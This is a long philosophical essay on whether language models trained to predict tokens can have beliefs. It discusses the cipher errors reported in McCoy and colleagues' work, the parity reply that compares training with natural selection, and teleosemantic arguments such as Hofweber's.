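A next-token predictor might rely on superficial patterns or might have a general ability, so the training objective doesn't imply that its success will be fragile. A critic might respond that the next-token explanation does predict fragility, and that small changes to the story about Sally will cause the model to fail. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial patterns, and such failures would count against a general ability.

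Critics may be able to predict very little from the next-token prediction objective alone, but they can combine it with what they know about the training text, and this has led to specific, correct predictions.

### Errors that the objective predicts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to infer how language models behave from the problem they are trained to solve. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

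Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding it requires only counting backwards, and each coded message has exactly one correct answer. To see why likelihood might matter anyway, McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule. Choosing the output with the highest P(output | input) is equivalent to choosing the one with the highest value of

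P(input | output) × P(output).

The first term measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. For a perfect decoder only one candidate fits, so the second term doesn't matter, but for an imperfect one several fit to some degree. Suppose the message really ends "a bridge of their owl", and a model rates "owl" as fitting the code six times as well as "own". If "own" is a thousand times as likely in that sentence, the model will still answer "own". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made this error.

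McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which each letter had been shifted 13 places through the alphabet, a cipher people often use online to hide spoilers. It decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answers were ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13 per cent when they were strings such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The frequency of the task made an even bigger difference. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on each of the three shifts most common on the internet (1, 3 and 13) and below 3 per cent on all the others. It got 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2, which can hardly be harder to decode. With a shift of 10, it sometimes ignored the message and produced a famous quotation instead, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

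Other tasks followed the same pattern. GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80 per cent of the time and in reverse alphabetical order 32 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that people mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order on the internet. People mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent of the time in descending order.

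These results are a good answer to the charge that the critics' explanation predicts nothing. They are also some evidence of how GPT-4 decoded the messages. A system that counted back through the alphabet would do about as well with a shift of 2 as with a shift of 3, so GPT-4 was probably not applying a single general procedure. It wasn't simply looking up memorized sentences either, because it decoded about one in eight of the strangest strings, which the researchers had made themselves by replacing words and shuffling the order.

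McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones, and they note that prompting a model to work step by step can greatly improve its accuracy. They also say that their use of Bayes' rule describes the problem the model has to solve, which it may do without ever calculating the two terms separately. Their argument gives a reason to expect certain errors but doesn't identify the mechanism that produces them.

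A system can also be drawn towards familiar text and still have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the "Moses illusion", in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", even though many of them know it was Noah. The familiar wording triggers a familiar answer before they compare the question with what they believe. An error like this shows that a belief failed to guide one answer, but more evidence is needed to show that the belief was absent.

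### Do the effects persist in reasoning models?

Since GPT-4, companies have trained models to reason through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on an early example, a preview version of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had trained it with rewards for solving problems and, the researchers assume, with a great deal of next-word prediction as well.

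o1 did much better than GPT-4 on unusual tasks. When asked to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, GPT-4 succeeded 3 per cent of the time and o1 99.9 per cent. But o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On the cipher with a shift of 13, it ranged from 92 per cent for the most probable sentences to 47 per cent for the least probable.

The effect of unusual tasks partly returned on harder problems. When all the words in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was again better at alphabetical order than at the reverse. Even where its accuracy was nearly equal, it sometimes produced more hidden reasoning text for the rarer version. For example, it produced far more for the second-letter task than for the ordinary first-letter one.

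McCoy and colleagues think that both the improvement and the remaining weakness make sense given how OpenAI trained o1. They also think that anyone predicting a system's behaviour from its training has to consider every kind of training it received. Next-token prediction is therefore a less complete guide to models that have had extensive training of other kinds.

There is less evidence on later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating better instructions for language models and tests it on shift ciphers, including with reasoning models. The method helped more with uncommon shifts than with common ones, and it improved the results of weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini on its low setting. This suggests that rare ciphers still left more room for improvement, but the experiment was not designed to separate the effects of McCoy and colleagues' two kinds of probability.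 Researchers do not appear to have repeated the original tests on the leading models of 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones.

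## Are humans "just" products of fitness maximization?

Under natural selection, a trait tends to spread if it raises inclusive fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, either through its own offspring or through relatives who carry the same genes. Inclusive fitness does not measure truth, and neither does a language model's loss. Yet natural selection produced human brains, and humans have beliefs. Several researchers have therefore answered critics of language models with the parity reply, which applies the critics' argument to people.

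The reply is a reductio ad absurdum. It starts from an opponent's assumption and derives a conclusion that the opponent can't accept:

1. Suppose that nothing has beliefs if the process that produced it optimized for something other than truth.
2. Natural selection produced humans.
3. Natural selection optimizes for inclusive fitness, which is something other than truth.
4. So humans have no beliefs.
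5. But humans do have beliefs.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Biologists disagree about whether selection strictly maximizes inclusive fitness, but step 3 needs only the weaker claim that selection does not optimize for truth. A few philosophers dispute step 5. Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland think that a mature neuroscience may show that nobody has beliefs. They can accept step 4, but then they have no reason to single out language models.

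### Four versions of the reply

Herrmann and Levinstein reply that humans are partly products of a process that maximizes inclusive genetic fitness, yet as a by-product we track the truth, "at least in some domains some of the time". This is a stronger claim than step 5, because a creature could have many beliefs and be wrong about nearly everything. They need the stronger claim because they are answering Shanahan, who holds that the mechanisms inside a text predictor can't be sensitive to truth.

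Hussain and colleagues offer what they call a facetious analogy, in which humans are "just next-child producers". They use it to challenge the assumption that a simple objective always yields a simple system, and they ask anyone who reduces a model's cognition to its training objective to explain why the same reduction fails for humans.

A third version compares the slogan with a debate in biology. According to the "gene's-eye view", which George Williams set out in 1966 and Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene*, selection acts only on genes. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that this view leaves out too much. For example, some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves in ways that disrupt the rest of the genome. To understand such a case, a biologist has to consider selection on both the gene and the whole genome.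 The philosopher David Hull accordingly distinguished replicators, the units that organisms copy and pass on, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and so determine which replicators get passed on.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think that people who see only next-token prediction make a similar mistake, because they describe how a model assembles a text but ignore how the text is organized. They imagine two models, one trained to answer baseball questions and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s but can't tell you how to whisk an egg. Their conclusion is about explanation, and they leave open whether models grasp meaning. Their verdict on biology is disputable, since the gene's-eye view still has defenders. But those defenders don't deny that people have beliefs,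 and the parity reply depends only on that.

The most detailed version comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He writes that everything about humans results from what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but someone solving a maths problem is thinking about the maths, not about sex or how the right answer will bring good grades, a good job, money and eventually children. His other example is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy, using a brain that evolution optimized for reproduction to decide against reproducing.

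### Proximate and ultimate causes

The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the classic statement of the distinction behind these examples in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). He asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air passed over that day. Mayr called these causes, which lie in the bird's body and surroundings, proximate. Warblers also eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so over many generations selection favoured birds that respond to such cues by leaving. Mayr called these historical causes ultimate, and he held that a complete explanation needs both kinds.

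You can know the ultimate cause of a behavior without knowing its proximate cause. Someone who knows only that leaving early saved warblers from starving can't tell whether the birds respond to day length, temperature or a shortage of insects. "Training rewarded accurate prediction" is similar to an ultimate cause of a language model's behavior. A belief, if the model has one, would be part of the proximate cause.

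John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). A taste for sugar helped people's ancestors when sweet things were mostly ripe fruit. People still crave sugar in supermarkets, where following the craving can damage their health, because they inherited the craving and not a general aim of leaving more descendants. If they had inherited that aim, they would lose the craving once it stopped helping them reproduce.

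The same distinction applies to a trained language model. Once engineers have fixed its weights and deployed it, nobody needs to compute a loss on its replies. The model runs whatever mechanisms training left in it, and these may or may not suit the prompts it now receives. It would be a mistake to picture the model working out how to lower its loss, or the monk working out how to have children.

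### What the reply proves

The supposition in step 1 is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. If natural selection produced humans, and humans have beliefs, then a system can have beliefs even if the objective that shaped it does not include truth. The fact that engineers trained a language model only to predict the next token therefore does not by itself show that the model believes nothing.

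The human case doesn't show whether language models have beliefs. Natural selection also produced oak trees, moss and bacteria, which have no beliefs on most accounts. It optimized them for fitness, as it did humans, so an origin in optimization for something other than truth is compatible with either having or lacking beliefs. A critic could make the weaker claim that such an origin makes beliefs unlikely, since most species produced by selection have none. That would be a fair point, but to apply it to language models, the critic would have to say whether they resemble oaks or people in the respects that matter for belief, which can't be determined from the training objective.

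The reply also works better against some arguments than others. It refutes the argument that a simple objective can produce only mechanisms too simple for belief. It has little force against Shanahan's argument that text alone gives a model no way to tell true from false, because humans can also see and touch things, so they aren't a counterexample. It also has little force against the argument that belief requires a history like the human one. A critic who makes this argument can consistently attribute beliefs to humans and deny them to language models, but still has to defend the requirement.

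Goldstein and Levinstein use a variant based on how a person learns rather than how the species evolved. They answer the stochastic parrots argument by noting that human cognition also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and that nobody concludes from this that humans understand nothing.

### Where evolution and training differ

A critic can say that evolution selected against false beliefs indirectly, through their consequences, whereas pre-training penalizes only bad predictions of text. An animal that misjudges a branch falls, for example. W. V. Quine, whom Levinstein and Herrmann quote, remarked that creatures that keep drawing the wrong lessons from experience have a "pathetic but praiseworthy" tendency to die before they can breed. Base models face no such physical danger, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that they lack, among other things, long-term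 plans, a body that can act on the world and any robust means of "bending the world to their will".

Every poor prediction raises a language model's loss. But the loss measures mismatch with the text, so the world affects it only through what people wrote. In a passage by someone who thinks that Burundi is north of Rwanda, the model gets a lower loss by predicting the mistake.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, makes this limit precise. Call two possible states of the world *w*₁ and *w*₂ linguistically equivalent if

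P(next token | context, *w*₁) = P(next token | context, *w*₂)

for every possible context. No text can then distinguish the two states, so training on text can't push a model to keep them apart. An animal with other senses might still manage it. Suppose nobody has ever written anything that depends on which of two pebbles on a beach is heavier. A child can pick them up and find out, while a model trained on text has nothing to go on. This is a real difference, but it covers only facts that leave no trace in text, and the position of Burundi is not one of them. Whether the traces are good enough for a model to separate truth from common error is a further question.

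Goldstein and Levinstein reply to the point about action by imagining a person who does nothing but read and write text. They think such a person could still have beliefs and desires. The example is persuasive if the person once had an ordinary childhood, but less so if she never saw or touched anything, which is closer to a base model's situation. They also note that some systems built on language models now control robot arms, so an objection that models lack bodies would not apply to every model.

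#### Blind mutation and calculated changes

Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help the organism, whereas gradient descent makes only changes calculated to improve the model's performance. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial difference between natural selection and machine learning, but they say it does not affect whether an internal state can have a function, since both processes favour some outcomes over others.

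Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that the two processes are similar. They describe a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries responses at random and repeats those that succeed. Suppose it has two responses, A and B, each with a learning weight of 1, so that it picks each half the time. If it tries A, succeeds and adds 1 to A's weight, it will then pick A two times in three. Similarly, if half of a population does A and half does B, and those that do A leave twice as many offspring, two-thirds of the next generation will do A. In both cases the successful response becomes more common in proportion to its success.

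The analogy with natural selection fits some stages of training better than others. In pre-training, the training text already contains the right answer, so the model doesn't try out a token and see whether it earns a reward. Reinforcement learning in post-training is closer to what Grzankowski, Downes and Forber describe. This difference doesn't affect the reductio, which depends on what a process optimizes for, not on how it finds improvements. But it does mean we shouldn't treat pre-training as a small-scale copy of natural selection and expect the same results.

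#### Should we compare training with learning?

No one inherits the belief that Burundi is south of Rwanda. As Alexander points out, the genome could not hold the vocabulary of a person's native language or the look of her mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn such things. Pre-training, by contrast, directly sets the weights that would store a model's standing beliefs, if it has any.

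Alexander makes this correction himself. He admits that the comparison with survival and reproduction is "slightly off", and that he keeps it because it is easier to teach. In his more careful version, evolution corresponds to the companies that design language models, and pre-training corresponds to what a person's brain does over a lifetime:

| | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **What shaped the method of learning** | Natural selection, which favoured survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
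| **What the learning improves** | Prediction of the next input from the senses, if predictive coding is right | Prediction of the next token |
| **What the learning builds** | Knowledge of tigers, arithmetic, geography | Whatever mechanisms the trained weights carry out |

Dalla Riva similarly compares a training run to the development of one organism. On this view, evolution happens only across successive generations of models, as developers copy some designs, vary them and abandon others.

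The middle row depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. In the standard version, higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower ones, which send back the difference between the prediction and the actual input. The brain then adjusts its connections to make the difference smaller next time. Someone who meets a tiger will better predict what she is about to see and hear if she has learned that tigers pounce. Alexander, who admits he is oversimplifying, adds that a child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". On this theory, he says, humans are "next-sense-datum" predictors, so if predictors couldn't have beliefs, humans couldn't either. Hussain and colleagues make the comparison more cautiously, writing that the objectives in such theories "may not be so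 different from next-token prediction".

Alexander writes that neuroscience increasingly treats predictive coding as a key organizing principle of the brain. Many neuroscientists would not go that far. The theory began with models of particular parts of the visual system, and the claim that it describes learning in the whole brain is much more ambitious. Some of the usual evidence also has other explanations. For example, neurons often respond less to a picture the viewer expects, as the theory predicts, but they also respond less to any picture they have just responded to. In a 2020 review of the evidence, Walsh, McGovern and colleagues reported the complaint that the theory has less empirical support than its influence would suggest, and explained that its distinctive predictions are hard to test.

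An older puzzle, about motivation, is why an animal that wanted only to predict its senses accurately wouldn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. Defenders answer that animals have built-in expectations, such as being fed, which a dark room would soon violate. Critics suspect that this answer just renames desires as predictions.

The parity reply doesn't need the whole theory, only some human learning that improves at a task other than finding the truth and still leads to beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein's appeal to statistical learning may be enough for that. But comparing models to human learning instead of evolution also gives the critic an objection. When a person predicts that a tiger will leap left and it leaps right, what she sees the tiger do corrects her prediction. She can also throw a stone to see how the tiger reacts. A base model's corrections come from a fixed body of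 text that includes novels, lies and mistakes. A critic could accept that predicting the world's effects on one's own senses leads to beliefs, but deny that predicting what people write does.

#### The richer environment

Hussain and colleagues grant that the environment in which humans evolved was perhaps richer than language models' training text. That environment, a complex nervous system and competition for resources may together have favoured intermediate goals that do more for cognition than next-token prediction does. But they argue that pre-training could also lead to such goals. People wrote most of the training text, and they wrote it to persuade, explain, sell or amuse. A model that picked up on those purposes could predict the text better, and might end up with similar purposes.

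Hussain and colleagues present this only as a reason to investigate. A critic who appeals to the difference in environments also has only a reason to investigate. By arguing about which environments favour belief, the critic gives up the claim that an objective that doesn't include truth is enough to rule out belief. The critic then has to explain what a text-only environment lacks and why belief depends on it.

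### Does natural selection favour true beliefs?

The comparison so far has assumed that humans get a good deal right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nothing in the evolutionary worldview suggests that cognition has any proper function other than forming true beliefs. The philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote that the brain's main task is to get the body parts where they need to be for the organism to survive, and that a better way of representing the world helps only insofar as it suits the organism's way of life. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues quote both in *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) and side with Churchland. If they are right, Herrmann and Levinstein's version of the parity reply can't use humans as its example.

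#### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga made the best-known case for doubt in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993). He argued that selection acts on behaviour, and that a false belief can lead to the right behaviour if it comes with a suitable desire. He imagined Paul, a prehistoric man who meets a tiger. Paul might think the tiger is a large, friendly cat and want to stroke it, but also believe that the best way to stroke it is to run away. He would then be as likely to survive as someone who recognized the danger.

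Let R be the claim that human ways of forming beliefs are reliable, N naturalism (the view that there is no God or anything like God) and E the claim that human minds evolved. Plantinga argued that

P(R | N and E)

is either low or impossible to estimate. Anyone who accepts both N and E then has a reason to doubt all of their beliefs, and these include N and E. He concluded that nobody can rationally accept both. Plantinga did not conclude that human beliefs are mostly false. He thought that they are largely reliable and that God had arranged this.

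In *Where the Conflict Really Lies* (2011), Plantinga argued that on a materialist view, a belief moves the body through its physical properties, so its content is as likely to be false as true. He calculated that if each of a thousand independent beliefs has a 50 per cent chance of being true, the probability that at least three-quarters are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the beliefs are independent. A person's beliefs about where objects are come mostly from the same eyes and visual brain areas, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If one mechanism produced all thousand beliefs and had a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, the chance that most of the beliefs were true would be about one-half.

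Paul's errors are also harder to survive than they first appear. If he generally thinks that running away is how to stroke an animal he likes, he will run away from his own dog. He stays alive only if his mistakes about tigers cancel out exactly, and so do his mistakes about cliffs, fires and food, including ones he has never encountered. Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober added in 1998 that selection can act only on variants that exist in a population, so Plantinga would need to show that minds like Paul's were among those variants, not just that we can imagine them.

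How seriously to take the example of Paul also depends on one's theory of belief. On Dennett's view, we would naturally say that Paul thinks the tiger is dangerous, since that is what he ought to think in his situation. A representationalist such as Fodor can't dismiss the example as quickly, because he holds that the content of Paul's internal state doesn't depend on what makes best sense of Paul's behaviour.

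#### The "fitness beats truth" model

Hoffman's group makes a narrower and more mathematical claim, about perception. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes 2010 simulations by Mark, Marion and Hoffman in which agents that responded only to fitness payoffs outcompeted agents that responded to how resources were actually distributed. Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and others offered a proof in 2021. According to *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), animals in the proof that use their senses to estimate the most likely state of the world compete with animals that use them only to get the highest payoff, and selection drives the first group to extinction.

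In a made-up example, an animal has to choose between two territories and can sense only roughly how much water each contains. Too much water is as dangerous as too little. Given the signals it receives, the first territory has a 60 per cent chance of a moderate supply, worth 10 units of fitness, and a 40 per cent chance of a flood, worth 0. The second has a 60 per cent chance of a fairly low supply, worth 8, and a 40 per cent chance of a slightly higher one, worth 9.

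The truth-first animal settles on the likeliest state of each territory, compares 10 with 8, and picks the first. The fitness-first animal compares the average payoffs:

first territory: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

second territory: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4

It picks the second, and over many such choices it leaves more offspring.

The result depends on how the model defines the competitors. The truth-first animal loses because it treats a 60 per cent chance as a certainty. An animal that kept all the probabilities and used them to judge which territory was better for it would make the same choice as the winner. *n Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023), which summarizes the model, notes that the fitness strategy also uses Bayesian estimation, which calculates how likely each state of the world is given the evidence. In the example, at least, good choices depend on accurate probabilities about water.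 Hoffman's group can reply that selection might tune an animal's response to each signal directly, without anything inside the animal representing water.

*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that the basic result is circular, since it amounts to saying that evolution favours whatever improves fitness. It also objects that the result does not explain how an animal would find the features of the world that matter for fitness. If the most practical way to find them is to track where things are and what they do, then fitness and truth do not compete.

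*n Walks in the Fictional Woods* points out that the model also holds the payoffs fixed. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, works through a small example with four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the first digit records whether a fruit is ripe and the second whether a snake is near. An animal that notices only ripeness has one bit of information and always judges the fruit correctly. Another animal recognises 01 and 11 but can't tell 00 from 10. It has 1.5 bits on average, but it has to guess about the fruit half the time, so it is right only 75 per cent of the time. An animal can therefore do better with less information if that information is relevant to its choice.

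But an animal that has to judge both the fruit and the snake needs to make more distinctions. Of the 15 ways to group the four states, only the one that distinguishes all four gives perfect scores on both tasks. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also note that extra distinctions never lower an animal's best score as long as they use no extra resources. Simpler perception does better when there are few tasks or when detail takes a lot of resources. Dalla Riva reports that Berke and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 simulations, where selection on many tasks reversed the result Hoffman's group had obtained for a single task. Humans use the same eyes for many tasks, so the many-task model seems to fit them better.

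*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* similarly argues that animals that must navigate three-dimensional space, such as bees and bats, need true internal models of that space.

Hoffman's group makes a second argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), which opposes the view that the order and geometry people perceive exist in the world independently of them. The paper argues that payoffs would rarely preserve such structure. If ten amounts of water have ten different payoffs, there are 3,628,800 ways to match payoffs to amounts, and only one ranks the payoffs in the same order as the amounts. Perceptions tuned to payoffs would then usually scramble the order. But this treats every matching as equally likely, and in nature similar amounts of water tend to have similar effects on an animal. An animal that uses water for drinking, bathing and fishing also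 needs a perception of water that serves all three purposes.

The group's position is less extreme than its slogan. In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Hoffman and Prakash compare perceptions to icons and argue that people should take them seriously but not literally. They grant that the icon of a cobra carries information about what will happen to anyone who grabs its tail, and that fitness "can be considered an aspect of objective reality". So even on this view, a person who believes that grabbing the cobra will hurt her is right about something.

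#### Misbeliefs that selection might favour

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett started from the default assumption that true beliefs are useful, and looked for false beliefs that natural selection had favoured for their effects. They ruled out most errors, because delusions come from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs, and ordinary mistakes come from its limits, such as incomplete information.

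Overcaution looks like a better candidate, but McKay and Dennett point out that people can act cautiously without holding false beliefs. Suppose that jumping away from a stick does a hiker 1 unit of harm and treading on a snake does 1,000. She should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above about one in a thousand, so nearly all of her jumps will be false alarms. She does just as well by estimating the risk accurately and following a cautious policy as by believing that the stick is a snake.

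Only positive illusions met their conditions among the candidates they surveyed. These are people's tendencies to overrate their own abilities and prospects, which may help them persevere or cope with illness. Even this case is open to the objection about policies, because if success would be valuable enough, someone can persist with a plan she knows will probably fail.

Other work suggests that the benefits of false beliefs arise in social life. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes a model in which agents misperceive the payoffs of dealing with their neighbours and cooperate as a result. An agent that suddenly saw the payoffs correctly could exploit its neighbours and do better for a while. Levinstein and Herrmann cite a similar model by Rory Smead. The agents in these models are wrong about what they stand to gain, which gives no reason to think they would also benefit from being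 wrong about where food is.

A model on the other side of the argument also needs careful interpretation. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) models a population divided among tasks whose payoffs depend on the environment. Selection favours the division whose proportions exactly match the probabilities of the environment's states. If seven years in ten are wet, seven plants in ten would be suited to wet years. The population then carries accurate information about rainfall, but no individual plant has beliefs about the weather.

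### What each answer does to the parity reply

If the pessimists are right that selection has left humans with mostly false beliefs, the reductio still shows that an objective can leave out truth without ruling out belief. It needs only the premise that humans have beliefs, and false beliefs are still beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's version would fail, however, because humans would no longer be an example of creatures that track the truth without being selected to. Shanahan says that belief in the fullest sense requires the ability to distinguish truth from falsehood, and a critic who combined that requirement with thorough pessimism would have to deny that people have beliefs. A critic who accepted the pessimists' view would also have to explain why anyone should trust human reasoning about language models.

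Plantinga's own position offers a way to reject the reply. If God guided evolution so that humans would know the truth, then the process that produced them was aimed at truth, and step 3 of the reductio is false. A theist who accepts this can consistently hold that an objective that doesn't include truth never produces something with beliefs. Few critics of language models have argued this way, and critics who are naturalists can't use this argument.

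On many subjects, natural selection may not have favored true beliefs, and people may reach them anyway through schooling, argument, measurement and other practices they developed later. Correct beliefs about prime numbers, for example, did not help our ancestors survive or reproduce. This would strengthen the reply in one respect, because people would then track the truth even where the original objective had not indirectly rewarded it. But learning and culture would explain why they do, and the critic could ask whether a language model has anything comparable.

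The evidence best fits a mixed answer. Selection seems to favour accuracy about things that an animal has to deal with in many different ways, such as the positions of objects, and to tolerate or even favour error where accuracy takes a lot of resources or is socially awkward. Herrmann and Levinstein claimed no more than this, since they limited their claim to some domains and some of the time. If so, the reply succeeds. Humans came to track the truth about cliffs and predators because mistakes about them reduced fitness, even though fitness is not truth. The critic can next ask whether mistakes about the world likewise make a language model worse at predicting text, and on which subjects.

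## Must a belief come from a process that selects for truth?

A critic can accept the parity reply and still think that training matters, because an internal state's history determines what it is for. Natural selection favours fitness, but it also gave hearts the function of pumping blood, and it may have given some brain states the function of being true. If pre-training never gives any state of a language model that function, people could have beliefs while base models lack them, even though truth was not the overall objective in either case.

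### Belief's aim at truth

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that beliefs aim at truth, and he used this idea to explain why nobody can believe something just by deciding to. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that Burundi is north of Rwanda, you could imagine that it is and say that you believe it, but the offer wouldn't make you believe it, because the money is no evidence about where Burundi is.

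David Velleman, in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), used truth to distinguish belief from similar states. A child pretending to be an elephant treats "I am an elephant" as true, and a mathematician may assume something in order to refute it. Neither is mistaken if the proposition is false, but someone who believed it would be. For Velleman, to believe a proposition is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. The believer doesn't need to have this aim in mind, since toddlers have beliefs without thinking about truth. The aim can belong to the mental systems that form beliefs and revise them when evidence comes in.

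But a mental system doesn't want anything, so the critic has to explain how it can have an aim. The usual explanation uses the biological idea of a function.

### Proper functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but the heart's function is to pump. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains the difference by the heart's history. Roughly, an effect is a proper function of a trait if earlier versions of the trait had that effect and the trait spread partly because of it. Hearts spread because they moved blood, and the noise was a side effect. A heart that has stopped pumping is therefore defective, because pumping is still its function, while a silent heart that pumped well would not be.

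Millikan, Fred Dretske and David Papineau used functions to explain how a mental state can be about something, an approach known as teleosemantics. Its main attraction is that it allows for error. When something small and dark moves across a frog's view, certain cells fire and the frog snaps with its tongue. If the function of the firing is to occur when there is a fly to catch, then firing at a pellet flicked past the frog is an error. The frog could never be wrong if the firing represented whatever caused it, because that would include pellets.

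Millikan and Papineau disagreed about how functions determine content. For Millikan, a state's content depends on what the mechanisms that use it need to do their jobs. The frog's tongue and stomach need food within reach. Papineau held that a belief is true exactly when acting on it would satisfy the desires behind the action. The woman walking to her fridge for a beer has a true belief if the beer is there.

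Dretske thought that learning within a single life could also create functions. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs whenever a certain tone sounds. If pressing a bar during the tone brings food, the rat learns to press when it is in that state, because the state indicates the tone. Dretske's version is especially relevant to language models because it requires no ancestors, only a learning process that gives a state its role because of what the state indicates.

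### Hofweber's argument

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of belief's aim to language models. They first reject a quick argument that models know things, such as the capital of France, and so must have beliefs, since knowing something involves believing it. They point out that a person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife.

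They then grant something that Bender would deny, that some of a model's internal states represent the world. Their question is whether any of those states are beliefs, and for base models they argue as follows:

1. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, so truth is part of belief's standard of correctness.
2. The standard of correctness for an internal state depends on what the state is supposed to do.
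3. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help it match the probabilities of tokens in its training text, and nothing else.
4. So truth is not part of their standard of correctness.
5. So none of them are beliefs.

Their example for step 1 is someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. The imagining can be false without being defective, but a false belief that they are head chef is defective, even if it makes them more confident in the kitchen.

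The argument is meant to hold even if a model builds an accurate picture of the world to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues ask us to suppose that a simpler, inaccurate picture would let the model learn the text more efficiently. That picture would do everything it was supposed to do, even though it was inaccurate. They accept that a true picture will usually help more, but they think its truth is only a means to learning the data.

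They endorse this argument for base models, with a hedge. They end by stating in their own voice that "pre-trained language models as such do not generally have beliefs". Earlier, they sometimes write as though they were only exploring the argument. They call its conclusion "arguable", and they say the argument has force before turning to its limits.

They don't extend it to all language models. They argue that if human raters reward truthful answers during post-training, a model's states can acquire truth as a new goal and so become beliefs. A camera could have a similar effect if its images keep the model's states in line with the model's surroundings. So could pre-training on text that engineers chose because it was true. They conclude that models of these kinds "might well have beliefs".

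The same reasoning affects whether a model should be consistent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, but a base model learns from text full of them. Hofweber and colleagues therefore see no reason to demand consistency from a base model, since it would be failing at its task if it didn't reproduce those contradictions. A model trained to be truthful should be consistent, because contradictory statements can't all be true.

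They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes to get *as*(*p*), and do the same for all the ways of saying no to get *ds*(*p*). The model's credence is then

cr(*p*) = *as*(*p*) / (*as*(*p*) + *ds*(*p*)).

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.6 to saying yes, 0.15 to saying no, and 0.25 to changing the subject. Its credence is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8, because the measure divides by the total for yes and no to exclude evasive answers. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the measure fails for a model that has learned to lie.

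Anyone can do this calculation for a base model as well as for a chatbot. If both score 0.8 on "Burundi is south of Rwanda", the chatbot's score may measure a belief, but on this account the base model's does not, because the two models were trained differently.

### What does prediction select for?

Step 3 is open to challenge. A heart pumps blood only as a means to survival and reproduction, yet pumping is still its function. If only the final result counted, every organ's sole function would be to spread genes, and there would be nothing wrong with a false belief that raised fitness. The parity reply would then apply again, because human beliefs wouldn't have truth as their standard either. Hofweber and colleagues need to show that truth is a means to fitness in humans but not a means to low loss in models.

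The example of an inaccurate but efficient picture shows that representing the truth isn't always a step towards predicting text well. But it may not always be a step towards human survival and reproduction either. If McKay and Dennett are right about positive illusions, natural selection has favoured some false beliefs people hold about their own abilities. That wouldn't show that people have no beliefs about other things, such as rivers.

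Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world accurately can help a model predict text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics, so training on prediction may select for states that track the world. Similarly, natural selection favoured frogs that left more offspring, and the frog's detector helped them do so by locating flies.

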